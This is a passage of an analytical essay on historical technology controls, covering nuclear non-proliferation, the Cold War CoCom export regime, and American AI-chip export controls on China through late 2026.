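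None of these mechanisms would have been enough alone. Technical difficulty gave governments time, often years, to find a programme and put pressure on it, but whether they used that time depended on politics. The United States objected to Pakistan's programme, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan's help, and Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said then that "we will now set that aside for the time being."

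### A separate American aim

In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that the United States has tried throughout the nuclear age to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the damage when it could not. He treats this as a separate aim from containing the Soviet Union. If containment had been its only aim, Washington might have welcomed more nuclear-armed allies, as the French general Pierre Gallois urged, because they would have kept Moscow under pressure. Instead, it used treaties, alliances, sanctions and even preventive military action to limit the spread, against friends as well as enemies. Gavin attributes this to self-interest, because American leaders wanted to protect their country from nuclear attack and keep their freedom to act abroad. In his later essay *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), he points out that they often worked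 with Moscow at the expense of their own allies. They also kept up the effort after the Cold War, when there was no longer a Soviet Union to contain.

Another historian in the 2017 forum, Leopoldo Nuti, thinks Gavin makes the policy look too consistent. In the late 1950s Eisenhower gave priority to strengthening NATO and stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces. In 1960 a congressional committee found that American control over some of them had become dangerously weak. Nuti argues that Washington changed its priorities mainly because the Soviet Union became able to strike American cities. An ally with nuclear weapons might then drag the United States into a war that would destroy it.

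Julia Macdonald, a political scientist in the forum, objects to Gavin's method because his list of tools includes both nuclear cooperation with allies and refusals to cooperate, so it is hard to say what would fall outside it. Nuti better explains the timing of the change, while Gavin better explains why the policy survived the Soviet collapse. If Nuti is right, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. They had not done so in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly and the Soviet Union was racing to break it.

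### What the count of nuclear states leaves out

The number of nuclear states is a poor guide to the number of weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe put the world's stock at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. It peaked at around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. In the terms used for AI, governments had some success containing the technology's spread but, for decades, almost none containing its development.

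Gavin's account suggests that one aim interfered with the other. To persuade allies that they did not need their own bombs, the United States had to convince them that it would risk nuclear war to defend them. He argues that this is largely why it built bigger and more threatening forces than it needed to deter an attack on itself. Those forces made Soviet leaders doubt that their own forces would survive a first strike, which gave them reasons to build more weapons and keep them ready.

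Some of the most dangerous moments involved the United States and the Soviet Union, which the treaty allowed to keep their weapons. In 1979 a training program loaded into an American warning computer falsely indicated a huge Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge that it was a false alarm. Limiting the number of nuclear states did not prevent these errors, though more arsenals would have meant more chances for similar ones. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons was less dangerous than others believed, because the weapons make states cautious. India and Pakistan still fought a war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, though they kept it limited, as Waltz might have expected.

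Countries without nuclear weapons also complain that the treaty is unequal. Their promise not to acquire the weapons took effect when they joined, and inspectors check that they keep it. The nuclear states promised only to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. India's leaders gave this inequality as a reason for staying out. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

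### The treaty and the arsenals in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members failed to agree on a final document at the review conference that ended on 22 May 2026, their third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the failure "disastrous for this regime".

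Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue also deadlocked the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and concludes that such meetings should not focus on regional disputes. That would make agreement easier, but the dispute over Iran concerns the treaty's basic bargain. If a country's sites can be bombed even after it opens them to inspectors, other governments may be less willing to accept inspection. But many delegations wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

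New START, which had capped the two largest nuclear arsenals at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. This left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). They mention reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

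On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date and announced no talks on limiting their arsenals. China has long refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

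## 1949 to 1994: how Western allies controlled technology exports

While American and Soviet diplomats worked together to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, the United States and its allies were trying to keep a much wider range of technology from the Soviet Union. They had founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to do this. The United States needed partners because companies in Western Europe, and later Japan, could make many of the same goods.

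### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They never signed a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that members kept CoCom a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their trade discrimination against the Soviet bloc. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno, who wrote the CoCom history *Economic Containment* (1992), recalls that the members planned to meet every week and kept their work confidential.

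The delegates met in Paris and maintained three lists (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). One covered atomic energy and another covered weapons. The third, which caused most of the arguments, covered industrial goods with military uses. It included goods designed or mainly used for making arms, goods containing know-how that would significantly help to make them, and goods that the Soviet bloc needed for military production and probably could not make itself.

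A government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception. For the less sensitive half of the industrial list, each government could decide for itself. For the rest, the others had eighteen days to answer, with a possible two-week extension, and any of them could veto the request. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023) reports that the United States used its veto most often. But adding an item to the list also required unanimity, so a single reluctant ally could keep it off.

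CoCom could not punish anyone, and each government licensed its own exporters and policed its own borders. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to any country that let strategic goods reach the Soviet bloc, but the threat mattered less as Western Europe recovered. CoCom had a staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

A case from 1976 shows how CoCom's controls could hurt a company that followed the rules without keeping technology from the Soviet Union. The Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell the Soviets ten metal-forming presses. American officials refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed their minds on learning that the Soviets could get similar machines from France. They asked CoCom for an exception. The French had already exported such machines to the Soviets without asking, but because France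 never admitted this, CoCom rejected the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

### Why the controls kept growing

CoCom's members wanted to restrict goods that mattered to the Soviet military and leave other trade alone. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the controls still tended to expand, because civilian and military technology were hard to separate, because the United States used export controls to punish unrelated Soviet conduct, and because members of Congress attacked officials who seemed lax.

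The first problem became worse when American officials changed their idea of what they were protecting. In February 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, published what became known as the Bucy Report (Defense Science Board, 1976). The task force called control of design and manufacturing know-how "absolutely vital" to American superiority. A country that learns to make computers, rather than just buying one, can equip its whole military. The task force therefore wanted officials to concentrate on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, the key machines for making and testing products, and products that came with a great deal of technical information.

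This was meant to make the controls more selective, and the panel recommended shorter CoCom lists (Kline and Hwang, 2021, *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*). But know-how is harder to classify than a product. Officials can ask whether a truck is going to an army or a farm, but knowledge of how to build engines is useful to both. The Bucy Report even argued for controlling computers in ordinary commercial use, on the grounds that they increased the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. To apply the panel's ideas, the Defense Department then drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List, which ran to 800 pages by the late 1980s.

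CoCom's members agreed to deny the Soviets supercomputers, but Soviet engineers might be able to get some of the same power by linking many personal computers together. American officials therefore wanted to control personal computers too, and their allies objected that anyone could buy one in a shop. Both sides were right, which makes this kind of dispute hard to settle. If officials judge machines by what a determined enemy might do with enough of them, they will find very few useful ones safe to sell.

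Presidents also used export controls to respond to events that had little to do with technology. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan restricted exports after the trial of the Soviet dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland. At other times, American officials favoured loosening the controls to encourage arms agreements. George Shultz, later Reagan's secretary of state, called this "light switch diplomacy" in 1979, because companies could not tell whether a sale that was legal one year would be legal the next. Reagan's administration also wanted China as a counterweight to Moscow, so it allowed China technology at twice the level the United States had permitted the Soviet Union before the invasion of Afghanistan. The allies had agreed to keep military technology from Moscow, and they did not want CoCom to become a way to reward and punish governments.

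In Congress, opponents of détente publicized cases in which Western trade seemed to have helped the Soviet army. One such case came in 1979, when Soviet units entered Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western companies had helped to equip. Officials could expect public blame for approving a sale like that, but nobody was likely to notice if they blocked a harmless one. This encouraged them to restrict more than they needed to.

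Despite these pressures, the controls both expanded and contracted over the period. Western governments imposed an almost total embargo in the early 1950s, then cut it back to a narrow list that worked reasonably well in the 1960s. They loosened controls further during détente, tightened them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and loosened them again when Mikhail Gorbachev was in power. The mission creep that Lind and Mastanduno describe came mostly in bursts, after crises made restraint look foolish. Governments sometimes reversed it, usually when relations with Moscow improved.

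### The pipeline crisis of 1981 and 1982

The worst quarrel among the allies was over goods that CoCom allowed them to sell. In the early 1980s, West European governments were planning to buy Soviet gas through a new pipeline from Siberia, and their companies had contracts to supply equipment for it. Reagan's administration disliked the project, and after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies using American technology under licence.

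This was an extraterritorial control, a national rule applied to foreign companies because their goods depend on that nation's technology. The United States was the only CoCom member that claimed such a power over goods already abroad, and some allies saw it as an attack on their sovereignty. In the European view, Washington was punishing Moscow for events in Poland by forbidding British, French, West German and Italian companies to carry out contracts that were legal in their own countries. Meanwhile, American farmers were selling grain to the Soviet Union, because Reagan had lifted Carter's grain embargo the year before.

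Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, objected that the policy was costing British workers their jobs. "We have been deeply wounded by a friend," she said. The French foreign minister warned that the policy might be remembered as "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance". European governments told their companies to ignore the American ban and deliver the equipment. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. In return, the allies agreed to little more than studying East-West trade. Siberian gas began flowing to Western Europe in 1984. Lind and Mastanduno quote a judgement that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

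European companies depended on American designs, which gave Washington leverage over them, but politics limited how far it could use that leverage. The companies also had to obey their own governments, which would not give up the pipeline. This difference in attitude was partly economic. In the early 1980s, the Soviet bloc accounted for less than 2 per cent of American exports but 2 to 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger West European countries. European governments also tended to believe that trade would improve relations with Moscow, so they saw political as well as commercial benefits in the pipeline.

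CoCom survived the crisis. In January 1982 its members had held their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years, at Reagan's request, and they held further high-level meetings in April 1983 and February 1985. According to the National Academies, a scientific body that advises the American government, the members reviewed the industrial list and strengthened the secretariat. The governments that defied Washington over gas equipment were prepared to cooperate on technology with a clearer military use. I take this as evidence that they objected mainly to the scope and methods of American policy, since most of them still accepted the case for controls.

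### How the Soviets got what they wanted

In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, set up Directorate T to get around the controls and obtain Western equipment and technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand agents were doing this work around the world, including some sixty at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo. KGB agents placed people in Western companies, bribed customs officials and set up dummy companies.

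The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how Soviet officials decided what to collect. Design bureaus in twelve arms-related ministries requested particular documents and machines. The Military Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons production, turned these requests into a list, set aside money and assigned each item to the KGB, military intelligence or other collectors, such as the trade ministry. In response to one request, collectors obtained an American machine for testing memory chips, and Soviet engineers saved several hundred person-years of work by copying its design. They also copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept the equivalent American part number to avoid confusion.

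A separate Soviet programme obtained production equipment in bulk through traders who falsified licences or invented customers. Over roughly a decade, the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. The Pentagon identified more than 300 companies in over 30 countries that took part in such diversions. The Soviets also bought a good deal openly. Before 1980, they imported hundreds of tons of the high-grade silicon used in chips, which Western governments had not yet restricted.

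In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands, a figure often repeated since. Admiral Bobby Inman, another senior intelligence official, told a Senate hearing that May that the share was about 70 per cent, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Both men included open methods such as collecting published information, so not all of that share was stolen. The figures also leave out whatever the controls kept from the Soviets, because they are shares of what the Soviets obtained.

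Member governments weakened their own controls by granting exceptions, which rose to thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. Richard Nixon's administration allowed the American company Bryant Grinder to sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did the same, and some began exporting without asking.

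The Pentagon estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, largely because of equipment the Soviets had acquired. There are two reasons to treat this estimate with caution. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, put the American lead in electronics at about two to five years. If he was right, the Pentagon's starting figure was too high. The two estimates may have measured different things, but such a large difference suggests that nobody could measure the lead precisely. The estimate also comes from a report that the Pentagon published to persuade Western governments and companies to take the problem more seriously.

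According to the same report, Soviet collectors fully or partly met only about a third of the requests on their list each year, which the Pentagon took as a sign that export controls, company security and counterintelligence were having some effect. The list was also growing by about 15 per cent a year, which could mean that Soviet designers were frustrated or that they had come to expect that their requests would be met.

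### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules involved submarines. The Soviets learned from John Walker, an American sailor who sold naval secrets to the KGB, that the US Navy was tracking their submarines by propeller noise. They needed machines that could cut quieter propellers, and in early 1980 a Soviet trade organization approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow.

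Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine made a milling machine that could move along nine independently controlled axes as it cut, so it could shape very complex propellers. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms company, agreed to supply the computers that guided the machines. In 1981 the companies negotiated five contracts covering four milling machines, the computers, five years of service and spare parts, and a finder's fee for Wako Koeki. Toshiba Machine sold through its usual export broker to avoid making officials suspicious.

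To get licences, the companies declared that the machines had only two axes, which CoCom's rules allowed, and were for a civilian plant in Leningrad. The model named on the Japanese application did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures, but none of the trade ministry's inspectors questioned it. At least some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard. Over eighteen months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install it, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow then demanded money to keep quiet and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid, but American officials said they had pieced the story together from other clues. A Detroit newspaper made the story public in April 1987.

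Nobody knows how much damage the sale did. One Pentagon official estimated that it had advanced Soviet propeller technology by seven to ten years, and that the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion to recover its advantage. Other estimates were closer to $10 billion, and Marks gives one of $8 billion. Soviet engineers had also been making submarines quieter on their own. American officials later learned that Toshiba had sold the Soviets four five-axis machines in 1984, and came to believe that these, rather than the nine-axis machines, had made the propellers.

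Toshiba Machine had previously turned down Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government later defended those sales by saying the machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". Toshiba's reasoning doesn't excuse the sale, but it is easy to understand. If a competitor already supplies the customer, refusing to sell costs money and may not protect anyone.

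Norway and Japan had also spent little on checking exports. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the American Commerce Department's licensing office alone had 488. Japan's law had allowed its trade ministry to restrict exports only for economic reasons. Japan added international security as a ground that year because of the scandal, according to a National Academies account. It also promised to more than double its staff of 34 inspectors, lengthened prison terms for violators and banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. Two top executives of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade and prosecuted its manager.

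The American response was angrier. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years and barred both companies and Toshiba itself from American government contracts. France received no comparable punishment, although French companies had helped start the trouble.

The Toshiba scandal broke just as American companies were winning the argument for fewer controls. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the system cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the Academy's study had encouraged reformers but that the scandal had then set them back. Richard Perle, who had recently left the Pentagon after years of pressing for tighter controls, complained of "commercial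 greed". Congress eventually put the sanctions in the same 1988 law that narrowed export restrictions. This was sensible, since the United States had a better chance of enforcing a shorter list of controls.

### Did the controls work?

If the controls were meant to keep the Soviet Union from becoming the military equal of the United States, they failed, because it remained a dangerous opponent for four decades. It is harder to say whether they helped the West stay ahead. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it delayed their progress. But according to Kline and Hwang's summary, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that export controls did not significantly hamper communist states.

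Marks gives the controls much more credit. He thinks it is not much of an exaggeration to say that they and NATO played the key role in defeating the Soviet bloc. As evidence, he recalls that Russia after 1989 looked more like America in the early 1950s than like a modern Western country. But CoCom had never stopped the Soviet Union from making decent consumer goods. Marks also points out that Stalin and his successors chose to keep their economy largely closed to the West, which acted as another export barrier. It is therefore hard to know how much of the backwardness he describes came from Western controls.

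Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviets obtained much of the technology they needed, but that the Soviet economy kept them from spreading it through their industries or improving on it. Factory managers could miss their production quotas if they stopped work to install something new. Factories also had trouble finding suppliers for unfamiliar parts. Hanson found that imported chemical plants left Soviet industry dependent on further imports. In one case, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

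American intelligence officials thought this argument had made people complacent. In an April 1984 discussion recorded in *Letter to John McMahon from Anne Keatley* (Keatley, 1984), McMahon said the claim that the Soviets could not use what they acquired was a "very glib saying" that had proven false. According to an intelligence estimate from the period, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, Western technology had been a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers since the early 1970s.

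Separating the Soviet military from the rest of the economy makes the two views easier to reconcile. Arms factories had the best engineers and first claim on money and materials, so they could often put a Western design to use. Civilian factories could not, and little of what the military learned reached them. The inability to absorb technology therefore explains Soviet economic decline better than it explains Soviet weapons. This weakens the case for crediting CoCom, because the military industries it was designed to hold back were the ones best able to use the Western technology they obtained.

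Even those industries were still following the West. Another estimate, the CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development*, expected them to keep depending on Western innovation, especially in microelectronics, and judged that Soviet leaders accepted the risk of embargoes because they gained so much from Western technology. The Pentagon predicted in 1985 that copying would become harder as chips grew more complex, and that the gap might widen again. Controls probably helped a little, since a buyer who smuggles in a machine may not be able to get service and spare parts from its maker. The Toshiba contracts, however, promised both for five years.

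On this evidence, I think Hanson's "probably" is about right. The controls made Soviet military progress slower and more expensive in some fields, but the West stayed ahead mainly because its own companies kept innovating. Mastanduno takes a similar view in the podcast, saying that such controls are worth the effort if governments keep the list short and expect only a modest contribution from them. The pipeline sanctions met neither condition, and they did more harm to the alliance than to Moscow.

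### After the Soviet Union

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1996, they and other countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and tell one another about certain sales. But they name no target country, and no member can veto another's exports.

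## 2018 to 2026: American chip controls on China

For more than twenty years after CoCom closed, Western governments treated China mainly as a market and a place to manufacture. The United States then returned to denying technology to a rival, starting with two telecommunications companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, which had violated American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not make its phones and network equipment without American parts, and within weeks it had stopped most of its business. Trump then announced that he was working with Xi Jinping to save the company. In July his administration lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. Chinese leaders learned how much damage an American export ban could do and that the president would bargain over one.

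In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave presidents broad power over exports with no expiry date. In May 2019 the administration put Huawei, ZTE's larger competitor, on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American technology. It hoped to keep Huawei's equipment out of other countries' 5G phone networks. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips made abroad with American tools, and Huawei lost its supply of 7-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Huawei built its 5G base stations with older 28-nanometre chips instead.

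### From two companies to an industry

The Biden administration targeted China's whole advanced chip industry. Its rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export to China any chip above two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Data exchange mattered because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, which must keep passing results to one another. The thresholds covered the A100 and H100, the best processors from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. The rules also restricted sales of chipmaking machines and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

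Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and were therefore legal to sell. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 the administration replaced the data-exchange test with limits on a chip's total performance and its performance per unit of area, which covered the A800 and H800 too. The update also required licences for 43 more countries, some of which had suddenly begun trading far more chips than before, and added to the controls several dozen technologies and materials used to make advanced chips.

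In December 2024 the administration added to the controls 24 types of chipmaking equipment, several software tools and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor much faster than ordinary memory. Until then, as the analyst Gregory Allen pointed out, Chinese companies could buy this memory in massive volumes because the earlier rules focused on processors.

The last large expansion of the controls, the AI Diffusion Framework, came in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced quotas. The framework also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, two days before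 companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the framework. The withdrawal appeared in a published rule only on 19 November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

### How small was the yard?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies of military importance while most trade with China continued. CoCom's lists were also meant to be selective, but they grew. Lind and Mastanduno expected the new controls to grow too, and found in 2025 that they already had.

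Much of that growth came from closing gaps in the earlier controls. A ban on the best processors achieves little if a Chinese company can buy a slightly slower one, order through Malaysia, or buy the machines and memory and make its own. Biden's officials could fairly say that in 2024 they were still guarding the same thing as in 2022, the ability to produce and use advanced AI chips in quantity. But a modern chip depends on so many tools, materials and programs that officials could go on finding gaps for years. Sullivan had also set a goal that gave them no clear point at which to stop. In September 2022 he said that the old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

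Other additions had little to do with chips. Washington put Chinese organizations on the Entity List for helping Iran's military modernize, supplying weapons to Russia, supporting China's activities in the South China Sea and helping surveil the Uyghurs. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington added six aerospace companies. Members of Congress have proposed restricting American investment in Chinese pharmaceuticals and even fashion. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." Each measure may have been justified, but together they went beyond what a Dutch or Korean official had accepted by agreeing to keep chips from the Chinese army.

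The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was a larger change than any of these. Its drafters wanted to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries, but they also wanted to decide where in the world companies could build the most powerful AI systems. The earlier rules were meant to contain a rival, while the framework was also meant to contain the spread of the technology. A government can defend either aim, but Sullivan's slogan of a "small yard" and a "high fence" fits the October 2022 rules fairly well and the framework badly, because the framework limited chip exports even to countries like Switzerland.

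### Reversals

Trump's second administration at first tightened the controls further. Within months it had added eighty more Chinese companies to the Entity List. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and that spring it also restricted American chip-design software. By August it had reversed both decisions, reportedly because China had agreed to relax its own controls on critical minerals. Nvidia also agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

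In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful processor, if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. American officials have since considered these sales case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still cannot buy. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China, although it earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

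Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software stay dependent on an American company, and that Huawei loses customers it needs in order to improve. This argument is reasonable and resembles what some European governments believed about trade with Moscow. But customers become dependent on a supplier only if they expect it to keep supplying them. A Chinese company that lost access to the H20 in April and could buy it again in August had good reason to buy the chips while preparing to do without them.

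The policy therefore suffers from both creep and instability. The armed services, other agencies and members of Congress push for more controls, just as they opposed CoCom's narrower lists. The president, meanwhile, has found that he can trade the controls for something else, a practice George Shultz called "light switch diplomacy" when earlier presidents did it. The two problems reinforce each other, because a longer list gives a president more to bargain with, and his bargains lead Congress to take the decisions away from him.

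Instability probably weakens the controls more than unnecessary restrictions do. An unnecessary restriction costs sales and annoys allies, but it still limits what China can buy. When officials announce a ban, lift it and threaten another, Chinese companies get both a warning and time to stockpile. The American government also can't easily tell the Dutch government that a machine is too dangerous to sell while taking a share of the revenue from H20s and H200s.

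### The Nvidia affair and the November rule

In November 2026 a scandal at Nvidia gave advocates of tighter controls an opportunity. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the American government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

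The allegations, whether or not they were true, changed what officials were prepared to do. Reuters reported that lawmakers were criticizing the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for refusing to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies, and that White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, released its rule on remote access. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule long-awaited and the latest sign of the scandal's influence. It could be both, since NSC 68 had also waited for presidential approval until North Korea invaded the South.

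The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Its main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips located outside China, which they had done openly for years. In 2023 the researcher Emily Weinstein pointed out that any Chinese company could rent Nvidia's A100s from a cloud provider, and that this was "totally legal". Data centres abroad now need a licence for the advanced chips they use to serve Chinese companies on a significant scale.

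According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that Washington regards as security risks, and extends them to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Qualifying companies with American headquarters can still take chips to those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction. The firm says the rule also tightens the requirements for contract chipmakers. A January 2025 rule requires them to presume that an advanced chip ordered by an unapproved designer is a restricted AI processor unless they can show otherwise, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to do so.

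The November rule tightened the controls but also narrowed them by reversing the AI Diffusion Framework, so most of the world no longer faces chip quotas. Licence requirements now cover roughly the same countries as they did after October 2023, plus five more. Targeting specific countries makes sense as a defence against smuggling, because Chinese buyers use some countries more than others. But it also gives those buyers a reason to look for another country that the requirements don't cover.

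### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced bills to tighten the controls well before the scandal, while the administration was loosening them. In July 2026 leaders planned to fold three of the bills into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who called on Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and science. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the measures. Nvidia had helped defeat a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, the year before.

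| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to attach it to the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips they ship abroad | Leaders agreed to attach it |
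| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China | Leaders agreed to attach it, but it may slip to 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres | Not one of the three bills; the AI Overwatch Act has provisions on the same problem |

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on one text. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed for the chip measures. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening a televised hearing at which Huang acknowledged that smugglers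 were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Scott had consented, but on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the Match Act too broad to go into the defence bill without changes. Congress still hoped to pass the defence bill before the end of the year. None of the four chip bills was yet law.

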